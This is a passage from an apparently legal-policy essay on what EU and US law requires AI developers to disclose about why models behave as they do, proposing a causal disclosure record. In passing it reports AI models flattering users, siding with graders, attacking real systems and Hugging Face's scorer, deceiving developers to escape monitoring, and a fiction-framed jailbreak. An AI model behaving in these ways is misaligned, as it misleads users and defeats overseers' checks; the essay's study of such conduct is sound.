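It is uncertain how often safety requires an account of a model's mechanism. Højmark and colleagues detected a tendency to please the grader without identifying any circuit. The successful audit teams did not rely on interpretability tools alone, so the audit does not show that those tools were indispensable. The evidence supports giving qualified investigators access to weights and training data more clearly than requiring a finished account of the mechanism. No developer could supply such an account for a large commercial model today, and a law requiring one would either ban these models or invite companies to present a partial account as complete.

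## What existing law requires to be disclosed

The main EU and US laws on AI require companies to disclose many things, but they do not require developers to provide a complete account of how a model works. The laws differ in who must inform whom and whether the information must include causes. People refused credit have the strongest legal claim to a causal account, while the public mostly gets labels, plans and test results.

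### A refused phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month. The credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had scored her automatically and judged her credit standing too low. Her dispute with the company led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union on what people can demand to know about automated decisions.

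The customer, CK in the judgment, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the score. The company had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from telling her more.

The phrase "equal weighting" explains little about what caused a decision. If the invented bank told the rejected applicant that it gave equal weight to income, payment record and address, she would know three factors but not which of them had counted against her.

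In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had already done enough to comply, although it had told CK nothing new. She took the matter to the Administrative Court of Vienna.

That court found signs that the company's information was false as well as vague. The company had told CK that her credit standing was very good, but the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as unable to pay even 10 euros a month. The court reasoned that if she could not check an explanation, any company could give a false one.

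An expert's list of what CK would need included her personal data, the formula behind the score, the value she had received for each factor and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to all of this.

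### What the European court decided

The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. On 27 February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that this gives them a right to an explanation. They can require the company using their data to explain, concisely and in plain language, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to it.

The word "actually" makes faithfulness a legal requirement, so a clear account of some other calculation would not be enough. If the company had sent CK one result while the operator relied on another, the company had to explain how it reached the second and why the two differed.

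The company had to give a concise and intelligible explanation, and neither handing over a complex formula nor describing every step in detail would have met that duty. The complexity of the calculation did not excuse the company from explaining it. A lender that uses a neural network therefore cannot answer a refused applicant by sending her the weights. She has a right to an explanation at a level of detail she can follow, and knowledge of the mechanism would be neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

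The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation from the company of how far different data would have changed the result. The invented bank, for example, could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant had missed no payments. But the Court did not specify which changes a company must mention. The bank could just as truthfully write that it would have approved the loan if she had earned 5,200 euros a month. She might then never learn that its record showed a missed payment, unless she used her separate right under the GDPR to see her data.

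One passage of the judgment requires only that people be able to understand which of their data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the company used those data. The press release is not binding, but its version fits the purpose of the right better. The Court held that people need the explanation so that they can give their view and contest the decision, and CK could not tell what to contest from a bare list of data.

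If a company considers some of the information a trade secret, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires it to give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the scores on the expert's list. The Court also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

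This procedure addresses secrecy but not the opacity that comes from a model's scale, since a judge who receives a billion weights will understand them no better than CK would. The Court did not adopt the expert's list as a minimum or say that CK must be able to verify the explanation herself. To check it, she must rely on the authority, which can demand any information it needs from the company, or on the Vienna court, which still had to decide her case more than five years after she won the first ruling.

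The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had already held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it heavily, so a scoring company cannot avoid the right simply by leaving the final decision to that other company. The right may not apply where an employee considers the score alongside other evidence and could easily depart from it.

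### The principal reasons for a refusal

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusals since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B. A lender that turns down an application must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The statement must give the "principal reason(s)". The lender may not simply say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet its internal standards. The duty is the same whether a person or a program made the decision.

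The reasons must be factors that the lender actually considered or scored, which is again a requirement of faithfulness. But under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". The shorter wording falls short of a qualitative causal account, which includes the direction of each influence. Most applicants would guess that the lender wanted a longer residence, but with a model trained on thousands of entries, that guess could be wrong.

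The commentary also describes ways to pick the principal reasons when a scoring system made the decision. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each entry with the average among people who only just passed, and report the entries on which she fell furthest short. It can also compare her with the average of all applicants. Some invented figures for the bank show that the choice matters:

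| Entry | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 1.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Missed payments | −2.0 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Years at address | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Score | −0.1 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 1.1 points for the missed payment when compared with people who barely passed, but 1.5 points for income when compared with all applicants. For a formula that only adds up its terms, these shortfalls equal the Shapley values averaged over each group, so Shapley values depend on the baseline in the same way.

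A letter that gave her both reasons would leave little out. However, the commentary advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help an applicant. If a model used 200 entries, a lender could follow the rule and still omit an important reason because of the comparison group it chose. American regulators could have prevented this by prescribing one method, but the commentary allows either method and any other that gives similar results.

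The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for the regulation, said in a 2022 circular that a lender may not use an algorithm so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the sample form. For example, a lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop should say more than "purchasing history". The agency can withdraw these circulars, but the duty to give specific, principal reasons would remain because it is part of the regulation.

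An American applicant is told of this right without having to ask, whereas CK had to request an explanation and then go to court for it. But the American lender only has to name factors. It does not have to say what would have changed the decision, which is the information the Court of Justice favoured and would help a refused applicant most.

### The AI Act's timetable

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, adds duties that apply whether or not a system uses personal data. On its *AI Act* page, the European Commission says the law is needed partly because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. This makes it hard to tell whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged in a job application or a claim for benefits. The Act classes many such uses as high-risk, including credit scoring and software that sorts CVs.

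The main disclosure duties are in Articles 13, 50, 53 and 86. In July 2026 the EU amended the timetable through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

| Provision | Who must inform whom | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Developer of a high-risk system informs the deployer | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
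| Article 50 | Developer or deployer informs people who encounter the system or its output | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 53 | Developer of a general-purpose model informs regulators, firms that build on the model, and the public | 2 August 2025 |
| Article 86 | Deployer informs the affected person | 2 August 2026, if read literally |

Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

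The start date of the right to an explanation in Article 86 is unclear. The amending regulation postpones three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right seems to have applied since August 2026. But it covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that no lending system counts as high-risk until December 2027, and a court may have to decide.

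The Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. However, public authorities and their suppliers must comply by August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

### Explanations from deployers

Under Article 86, a person affected by a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so CK would still rely on the GDPR.

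Article 86 will mainly be used for decisions in which a person takes part. Suppose a bank employee reads the model's score, looks through the file and refuses the loan. The bank could deny that the decision was solely automated, but Article 86 requires only that it was based on the system's output, which the bank could hardly dispute.

The wording leaves open how much the bank must reveal. The bank could describe the system's role by writing that the program produced a score and an employee considered it. This would be true, but the applicant would not learn what lowered the score. "The main elements of the decision" could mean the factors that led to the refusal, or only its terms, such as the amount and the date.

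The European consumer organisation BEUC argues for a demanding interpretation in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), because the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. The Court of Justice reasoned from a similar purpose in CK's case, so BEUC's reading seems more likely to succeed. Under that reading, the article would grant a right to a causal account of an individual decision, whereas the narrower reading would let a bank comply without naming any cause.

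A bank that buys its scoring system can explain only what it understands. Article 13 is meant to help by requiring developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to Recital 72, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, deployers should be able to understand how the system works.

The detailed list in Article 13 is less demanding. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. The last item is a qualitative causal account of the system's mistakes. For example, a developer might have to disclose that the score is less reliable for self-employed applicants. The article does not similarly require the developer to state which entries raise or lower the score.

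The instructions must describe, "where applicable", any technical features that help explain the system's output. A developer whose system has none could try to leave this item out. The general duty to make output interpretable limits this freedom, since a bank can hardly interpret a score of −0.1 without some idea of what lowers it. But the Act does not say how much explanation is enough, and the standards meant to make such duties precise are mostly unfinished. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, which covers quality management within companies.

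### Labels

The duties in Article 50 are easier to check. Developers must ensure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. They must also mark synthetic text, sound and images in a form that machines can detect. Developers of systems on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with this marking duty. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless someone has reviewed it and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it.

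Like the "this is AI" label on a chatbot, these notices reveal where something came from but little about why the system produced it. Deployers of emotion recognition systems might have to disclose more, because they must inform the people exposed "of the operation of the system". That phrase could refer to how the system works, but it could just as easily mean that the system is switched on.

### What a model is designed to optimise for

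Article 53 covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation from their developers. Developers must also give firms that build products on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. For the public, they only have to publish a summary of the training content.

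Developers who publish a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The exemption allows publication to replace documentation, but publication is a poor substitute for explaining the causes of a model's behaviour, because a firm that has all the weights may still not know how the developer trained the model.

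*Annex XI* lists what the documentation for the AI Office must contain. Most of it concerns how the model was built, including its architecture, its training data, and the computing power and energy used. The developer must also describe the key design choices and the reasons for them, and state "what the model is designed to optimise for", which comes close to giving a cause of the model's behaviour.

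A full answer for the version of GPT-4o that flattered its users would presumably have listed the reward signals, including the one based on users' clicks. An official reading it might usefully have asked whether the clicks would favour agreeable answers, but the document could not have established that the signal caused the flattery.

A model can also come to pursue something other than what its developers designed it to optimise for. Højmark and colleagues compared versions of o3 from a single training run and found that later versions sided with the grader more often. An accurate description of the run's design would be the same for every version, so it could not reveal this change.

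The same sentence of *Annex XI* requires "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". For the invented bank's formula, a developer could easily explain that the weight of −2 is the penalty for a missed payment. If "parameters" includes the weights of a large language model, as it does in Article 53, nobody could state the relevance of each one. This is the only place where the Act seems to require knowledge of the mechanism, and the words "as applicable" let developers avoid the requirement.

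Developers of models with systemic risk must add detailed descriptions of their evaluations and results, of any adversarial testing, and of how they adapted the model, including by fine-tuning. Where applicable, they must also explain how the software components fit together. The AI Office would learn a good deal from these additions about how a model behaves in tests, and something about its training, but not which parts of the training produced which behaviour.

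The European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) turns these duties into commitments that companies can sign. Under its transparency chapter, signatories promise to document each model, keep the documentation up to date and provide the relevant parts to firms that build on the model. The chapter comes with a standard form, whose sample answer on training describes a model that learns to predict the next word and then trains on human preferences. That answer would fit most chatbots, so it could not explain why one flatters its users more than another.

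Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the code does not create a legal presumption that a signatory complies; only a harmonised standard can do that.

### Training data

California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a broader account of their training data than the summary required by the AI Act. It also covers companies that substantially modify or fine-tune someone else's model. *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal, 2026) counts 12 categories of required information, including the sources of the data, their intellectual property status and whether they contain personal information. The paper also discusses possible enforcement through California's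 general law against unfair competition.

Training data are among the causes of everything a model does, so these disclosures can suggest explanations. If a developer reports that it used millions of customer service conversations, a researcher might suspect that training on them made the assistant agreeable. The law also requires a description of how the datasets further the system's intended purpose, but this gives the developer's reasons for using the data, which may differ from the data's effect. To test the suspicion, the researcher would have to train one model with the conversations and another without them, and a high-level summary is not enough to do that.

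The successful teams in the hidden-objective audit benefited from having the training data itself, because they could search it for the invented documents. A developer summarizing that data under AB 2013 might have mentioned synthetic documents without disclosing that they described the preferences of reward models.

### Safety plans in California and New York

In 2025 California also passed SB 53, which applies to developers of the most powerful models. Its sponsor, Scott Wiener, said in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that the bill would turn the companies' existing voluntary commitments into law. The bill followed a "trust, but verify" approach that an expert working group had recommended to the governor. The version in force since January 2026 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

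When a developer releases such a model, it must publish basic facts about it, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above 500 million dollars must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must cover how they assess a model's dangerous capabilities, decide whether to release it, protect its weights, involve outside evaluators, and address the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. With each new model, these developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.

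These documents let outsiders compare a company's conduct with its promises. If a company said it would test every model for the ability to help build biological weapons, and its report describes no such test, anyone can notice the omission. The law does not require the company to explain why a model behaved well or badly in a test. A developer could report that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests without discussing whether it refused because it recognised the danger or because it detected that it was being tested.

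SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. This should discourage companies from presenting a guess about a model's motives as a finding. It might also discourage them from offering any causal account, since a company that publishes only test results has fewer claims to defend. The exception reduces this risk if companies trust it to protect them.

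New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, follows California's approach in most respects. Large developers must publish their safety protocols, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027. Like California's, it requires plans and reports but not an account of what causes a model's behaviour.

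### Causes in incident reports

A law could most reasonably require a causal explanation after an incident, when there is a particular event to explain. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours.

Under the California law, one type of incident occurs when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. To recognise such an incident, the developer needs some idea of why the model acted as it did, because a false statement could also be an ordinary mistake. But the law requires the report to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved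 internal use of the model. A report on the attack on Hugging Face could meet these requirements without discussing whether the agents were trying to get the answers or to learn about the scorer.

In the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories promise to include a root cause analysis in their reports of serious incidents. The analysis must describe the outputs that led to the harm and the factors that contributed to those outputs, such as the inputs and any failure of safeguards. This is a qualitative causal account of a model's behaviour, which only signatories have promised to provide, and only to authorities.

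The promise covers only what the company knows, so an honest report could contain an untested hypothesis. Anthropic's first explanation of why Claude models attacked real systems was such a hypothesis, and experiments later showed that it was partly wrong. The code allows for fuller reports later, but whether they improve on the first will depend on whether the company runs such experiments.

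## What a developer should have to disclose

A company can comply with every AI disclosure law and still leave its users with little idea why its model behaves as it does. Whether the law should require more depends partly on how much developers already publish voluntarily.

### What developers publish now

The most systematic record is *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a Stanford University survey. Its researchers check each company's main model against 100 indicators, such as whether the company discloses the sources of its training data, and award a point for each one met. In 2025 IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. According to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, those two companies shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they did to reduce those risks. Five of the largest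 developers scored in the middle. The index's researchers suspect that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025. This is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it seems, because the 2025 edition introduced new indicators and added companies, including xAI. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* shows that seven of the 13 companies submitted their own reports and that the index team prepared the other six, including those on Anthropic and xAI. A company may therefore score low partly because it did not submit a report.

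In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they built their models. This may be because business customers can refuse to sign a contract until a supplier answers their questions. However, the group is so small that IBM's score alone raises its average.

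The index counts disclosed facts whether or not they explain anything. A developer could earn every point for training data without explaining why its assistant flatters people. The scores are also for models that are now old, such as o3 and Grok 3, and they predate California's disclosure laws, which took effect in January 2026. A new edition would give the first indication of whether those laws have made a difference.

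### Proposals for new duties

In July 2025 Anthropic proposed requiring the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and a system card for each model that summarises its tests and their results. California's SB 53 turned much of this into law a few months later.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends California's SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Regulating AI too early may entrench bad rules, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. Singer and colleagues would let companies design their own safety practices, require them to disclose the evidence for these practices, and give public bodies the power to check it. They also want California to ensure that companies report enough information about serious incidents. This change would add the most to causal knowledge, since SB 53 currently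 requires little more than a short description of each incident.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would go beyond disclosure. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals from members of Congress with similar aims. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would rely on independent organisations for testing, whereas the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. The SAFE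 AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a recent concession. The original FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the policy newsletter Policy Gradients. The concession matters to anyone who wants fuller causal accounts, because a state could try requiring them before Congress agreed to do so.

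Some critics want to require less disclosure. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would get rules that suit them. This is a stronger objection to licensing, which can keep newcomers out of the market, than to a duty to publish. But paperwork also costs small companies proportionally more, so a disclosure duty should depend on how many people use a model. xAI has gone to court even over the training data summaries that California's AB 2013 requires.

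### A candidate duty

Most of these proposals concern how dangerous a model is and who may stop its release. They pay less attention to why it behaves as it does. The evidence on causal accounts suggests a duty that would fill this gap, although it is a synthesis and nobody has proposed it in this form. The developer of a widely used model would keep a public record of:

- how it intends the model to behave
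- what it trained the model on and what it rewarded
- each known departure from the intended behaviour, with the best available account of the cause, the grade of that account, the evidence for it and the developer's confidence in it
- what it searched for and did not find
- what it cannot explain
- what it has corrected since the last version

The grade shows whether the developer has found part of the mechanism, explained particular outputs or only established a qualitative account. Without a grade, a company could describe a correlation in language that sounds like neuroscience. The duty does not require any particular grade. A developer that knows only that anxious users get more praise would comply by saying so.

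A statement of intended behaviour lets outsiders check whether the model behaves as its developer said it should. It would also help a court apply the SAFE AI Act's rule on unintended actions, since without one, a developer sued over an action could decide afterwards what it had intended.

"We found no problem" means little unless the developer also reports how hard it looked. Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations and the developer tests n of them, chosen independently. The chance of missing the behaviour completely is

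(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer that finds nothing in 300 conversations can therefore rule out rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. If the assistant has ten million conversations a day, 1% is 100,000 of them. The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, and the developer should have to defend that assumption.

### A sample entry

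The following entry shows what the duty would produce for the over-agreeable assistant. All the figures are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | The assistant judges a piece of work by the same standard whoever wrote it. |
| Training and rewards | The developer trained the model on sample conversations, then rewarded answers that expert raters approved of and answers that got a thumbs-up from users. |
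| Known departure | The assistant praised 34% of 2,000 flawed business plans when the user claimed to have written them, and 12% of the same plans when the user attributed them to a stranger. |
| Cause: claiming authorship | Claiming the work as one's own makes praise more likely. *Grade:* qualitative. *Evidence:* the paired requests differed only in that claim. *Confidence:* 99%. |
| Cause: users' clicks | Rewarding thumbs-up clicks made the difference larger. *Grade:* qualitative. *Evidence:* a version trained without this reward had a difference of 9 points instead of 22, with one training run for each version. *Confidence:* 75%. |
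| Searched for, not found | Praise for a decision to stop taking prescribed medicine did not occur in 3,000 test conversations, so a rate above 0.1% is unlikely in similar conversations. |
| Unexplained | The developer does not know what causes the remaining 9 points, or which features inside the model are involved. |
| Corrections | The first version of this entry blamed the memory function. Turning memory off made no difference, so the developer has withdrawn that claim. |

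A user who reads only the row on authorship learns to present a plan as a stranger's before asking for an opinion. Anyone with an account and enough time can also check the result. With 2,000 plans, chance alone would move the 22-point difference by no more than about 2.5 points in either direction, so a careful outsider who found a difference of only 5 points would have reason to dispute the reported figure.

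The claim about clicks is harder to check, because checking it requires the training data and enough computing power to train the model again. It also deserves less confidence, because two training runs can differ by accident and the developer made only one of each kind. In its second explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, OpenAI named the same kind of reward but reported no comparison of training runs, so this duty would have required it to give that explanation a lower confidence figure or call it untested.

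Retraining a large model to test one sentence of an entry could be extremely expensive. Developers can sometimes resume training from a version saved partway through, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, or run the comparison on a smaller model. An entry should say if the evidence comes from a different model, because the cause may not work the same way in the larger one.

### Trade secrets and copying

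Developers could object that their training methods are their most valuable property, and that a rival could use the record to copy what took them years to discover. Cofone and Strandburg accept that such copying can discourage innovation, but they add that competitors may also build on what they learn in ways that benefit everyone. They argue that the law can usually require developers to disclose the characteristics of their training data and the key parameters of a system's design without harming innovation.

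Secrecy protects embarrassing facts as well as inventions. Cofone and Strandburg recall that a program Amazon developed to screen CVs systematically disadvantaged women. That fact would have been of little use to rivals but would have mattered a great deal to applicants. One way to judge a claim of trade secrecy is therefore to ask who could use the information and for what. The sample entry reveals that the developer rewarded clicks, which a competitor could guess. It leaves out two details that would save a competitor real work: how strongly the developer weighted clicks and which conversations it trained on.

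Raw chains of thought are a harder case. When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in 2024, it showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, partly to protect its competitive advantage. A rival that collects enough raw chains can train its own model to imitate them, which is called distillation. But users who can't see the chains are more likely to miss what influenced an answer, because the models in Young's tests acknowledged hints far more often in their chains of thought than in their answers.

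Publishing every chain of thought might also make the chains less informative. A developer that expects customers to read them has a reason to train the model to write reasoning that looks good, and this could remove the signs of trouble that investigators look for. A better arrangement would give auditors the raw chains, including all those from serious incidents, and users a summary. The developer would then have to measure and publish how often summaries leave out an influence that the chain acknowledges. Users still couldn't check the summary of their own conversation, but they would know roughly how often summaries omit such influences.

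### Security and gaming

Publishing some known departures would also show people how to misuse the model. If a developer announced that its model explains how to make a poison whenever the request takes the form of a play, people would use that form to get the instructions. Researchers who find a flaw in ordinary software often tell the maker first and publish the details after a fixed period, so that the maker has time to repair it. An AI developer could similarly give the regulator the full entry at once, tell the public only that some fictional requests weaken the model's refusals, and publish the details after the repair. This works less well if nobody knows how to repair the flaw, because the public may then have to rely on the regulator for a long time.

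Another worry is gaming, where people use what they learn about a system to get results they do not deserve. Cofone and Strandburg exclude useful changes of behaviour from their definition. An applicant who pays bills on time because the bank published its criteria is not gaming the system, since the bank wants punctual customers. The worry is more serious when a model relies on something easy to fake, such as a particular word in a CV. But such a model is already choosing the wrong people, and its developer should correct it rather than keep the word secret.

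Developers can game disclosure too. If the law prescribed 500 public test questions, a company could train its model to do well on exactly those questions. Regulators could publish the kind of behaviour they test for but keep the questions secret, as schools do with exams.

### Compelled speech

American law treats requiring a company to publish information about its product as regulating its speech, so disclosure laws have to satisfy the First Amendment. LawAI, a legal research institute, says the outcome of a case can depend on how strict a standard the court applies, and warns that it has become harder to predict which standard judges will choose.

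The leading case is xAI's challenge to AB 2013. The company argues that the law violates the Fifth Amendment by compelling it to disclose trade secrets and the First Amendment by forcing it to speak (Sokhansanj, 2026, *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*). In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continues. The ruling treats the required summaries as commercial speech because they help people decide whether to use xAI's model or a competitor's (quoted on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026).

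xAI appealed. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which exists to defend free speech, took California's side in a brief of July 2026. According to Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), a few large companies control what people can find out about these systems, and transparency laws can help users make informed decisions as consumers and citizens. On 18 November xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, to reverse the judge's refusal. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, as Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026) reports.

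A victory for California would not settle whether the candidate duty is constitutional. AB 2013 requires developers to disclose where data came from, while the duty would also require them to say what they think caused a behaviour and how confident they are, which is closer to an opinion. A recent decision by the same appeals court on a climate law could be relevant. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*, California may require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy, but the court temporarily blocked the requirements to report indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

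If judges take a similar approach to AI, a law requiring developers to disclose the results of specified tests will be easier to defend than one requiring a company's theory of its own model. A cautious legislator could require developers to publish the paired comparison in the sample entry, with the method and the numbers, and to state whether they have tested any explanation. Readers could then draw most of the causal conclusion themselves. European lawmakers are not bound by the First Amendment, so they could ask for the explanation directly.

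### Too much information

Few people will read a long technical record, and current disclosures already seem to suit experts better than ordinary users. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI. Only 28% of the 250 end-users said that current transparency practices reflected their needs very well, compared with 53% of the 94 people who build AI products and 49% of the 56 policymakers. Smith and colleagues recruited most of the policymakers through acquaintances, so the policymakers' figure may not be typical.

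The team also measured how far 13 features, such as source citations and independent audits, fell short of what people wanted:

gap = average importance (0–100) − percentage who say the feature is available

If users rate a feature's importance at 80 and 50% say their tool has it, the gap is 30. The size of a single gap means little, because importance and availability are different things measured on the same scale. Comparisons between groups are more informative, and the gaps were considerably larger for end-users than for builders. Still, a survey of what people say they want cannot show whether they would read or understand it.

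Smith and colleagues conclude that no single format will serve everyone. The candidate duty could allow for this by having developers list the departures that affect the most users first, each in one plain sentence, with the evidence underneath for readers who want it. A regulator could also test the wording on a few hundred users before prescribing it. If these users read the entry on flattery and still could not say how to get a franker opinion, the entry would need rewriting, even if it was complete.

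### Vague wording

A company can satisfy almost any disclosure duty with claims that nobody could prove wrong. A subtler problem is a claim that is precise and true but leaves out what the company knows about the claim's margin.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report that described AI as making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this report with a private version that METR read. The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also said that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

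Anthropic's public statement matched its best guess, so it was not a lie, but few readers would have realized how narrow the margin was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

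This would not have happened if the developer had been required to publish its central estimate, the plausible range and the direction in which it suspected the estimate was wrong. Companies might respond to such a rule by inventing confidence figures, but outsiders could check these over time. If a developer states 75% confidence in each of 20 claims, about 15 should hold up under later testing. If only eight do, readers will know to trust the developer's later confidence figures less. Words like "likely" and "significantly" are too vague to check in this way.

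### The incentive not to look

The most serious objection to the candidate duty is that requiring developers to publish every problem they know about gives them a reason not to look for problems. A company that investigates its model thoroughly would have the longest list of faults and might look worse than one that never checked. OpenAI's launch tests for GPT-4o did not measure sycophancy, so a duty limited to known departures would not have required the company to disclose anything about it on launch day.

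Developers should therefore have to look for problems as well as disclose them. A regulator could list behaviours that every large developer must test for, such as flattery and deception, and set the minimum number of conversations to test. After a serious incident, the developer would have to test its leading explanation by changing the supposed cause, as Anthropic eventually did for Claude's attacks on real systems. It would also have to keep the model and the transcripts, so that investigators could run the kind of experiment that METR could not run after the attack on Hugging Face.

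Companies can also investigate risks poorly. METR (2026) judged that the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey about the use of Anthropic's model, and METR found problems with the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Counting tests would not have revealed these problems, so a competent reviewer has to read the methods.

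The law should also fine developers that never run a required test, but not those that test an explanation, publish it with a reasonable level of confidence and later correct it. The latter have met their duty, and if they are fined for such errors, lawyers will advise their clients to investigate and explain as little as possible.

### Who should receive what

Many of these objections apply only to public disclosure. Frank Pasquale, a law professor, argued in *The Black Box Society* (2015) for "qualified transparency", in which some information goes only to people who have a good reason to see it and a duty to protect it. What counts as a good reason depends on what the person is entitled to do. Brännström and colleagues cite the legal scholar Margot Kaminski for the point that someone with a right to have errors corrected needs to see the errors, while someone with a right against discrimination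 needs to see which factors the decision used.

Applied to the candidate duty, this gives four audiences:

| Audience | What it needs to do | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Choose a model, use it sensibly and criticise its developer | The record, without dangerous details or genuine trade secrets |
| Deployer | Decide whether the model suits a task and explain its output to the people affected | The public record, plus test results for that kind of task and notice of any change |
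| Regulator | Enforce the duty and decide what may stay secret | The full record, incident reports and a reason for each omission from the public version |
| Auditor | Check whether the record is true | The full record, plus the weights, training data, raw chains of thought and interviews with staff |

The developer discloses more to the auditor than to the regulator because checking a causal claim requires running experiments, and few public authorities have the staff for that. Regulators that hire such staff could also do the auditor's job, as intended under the SAFE AI Act.

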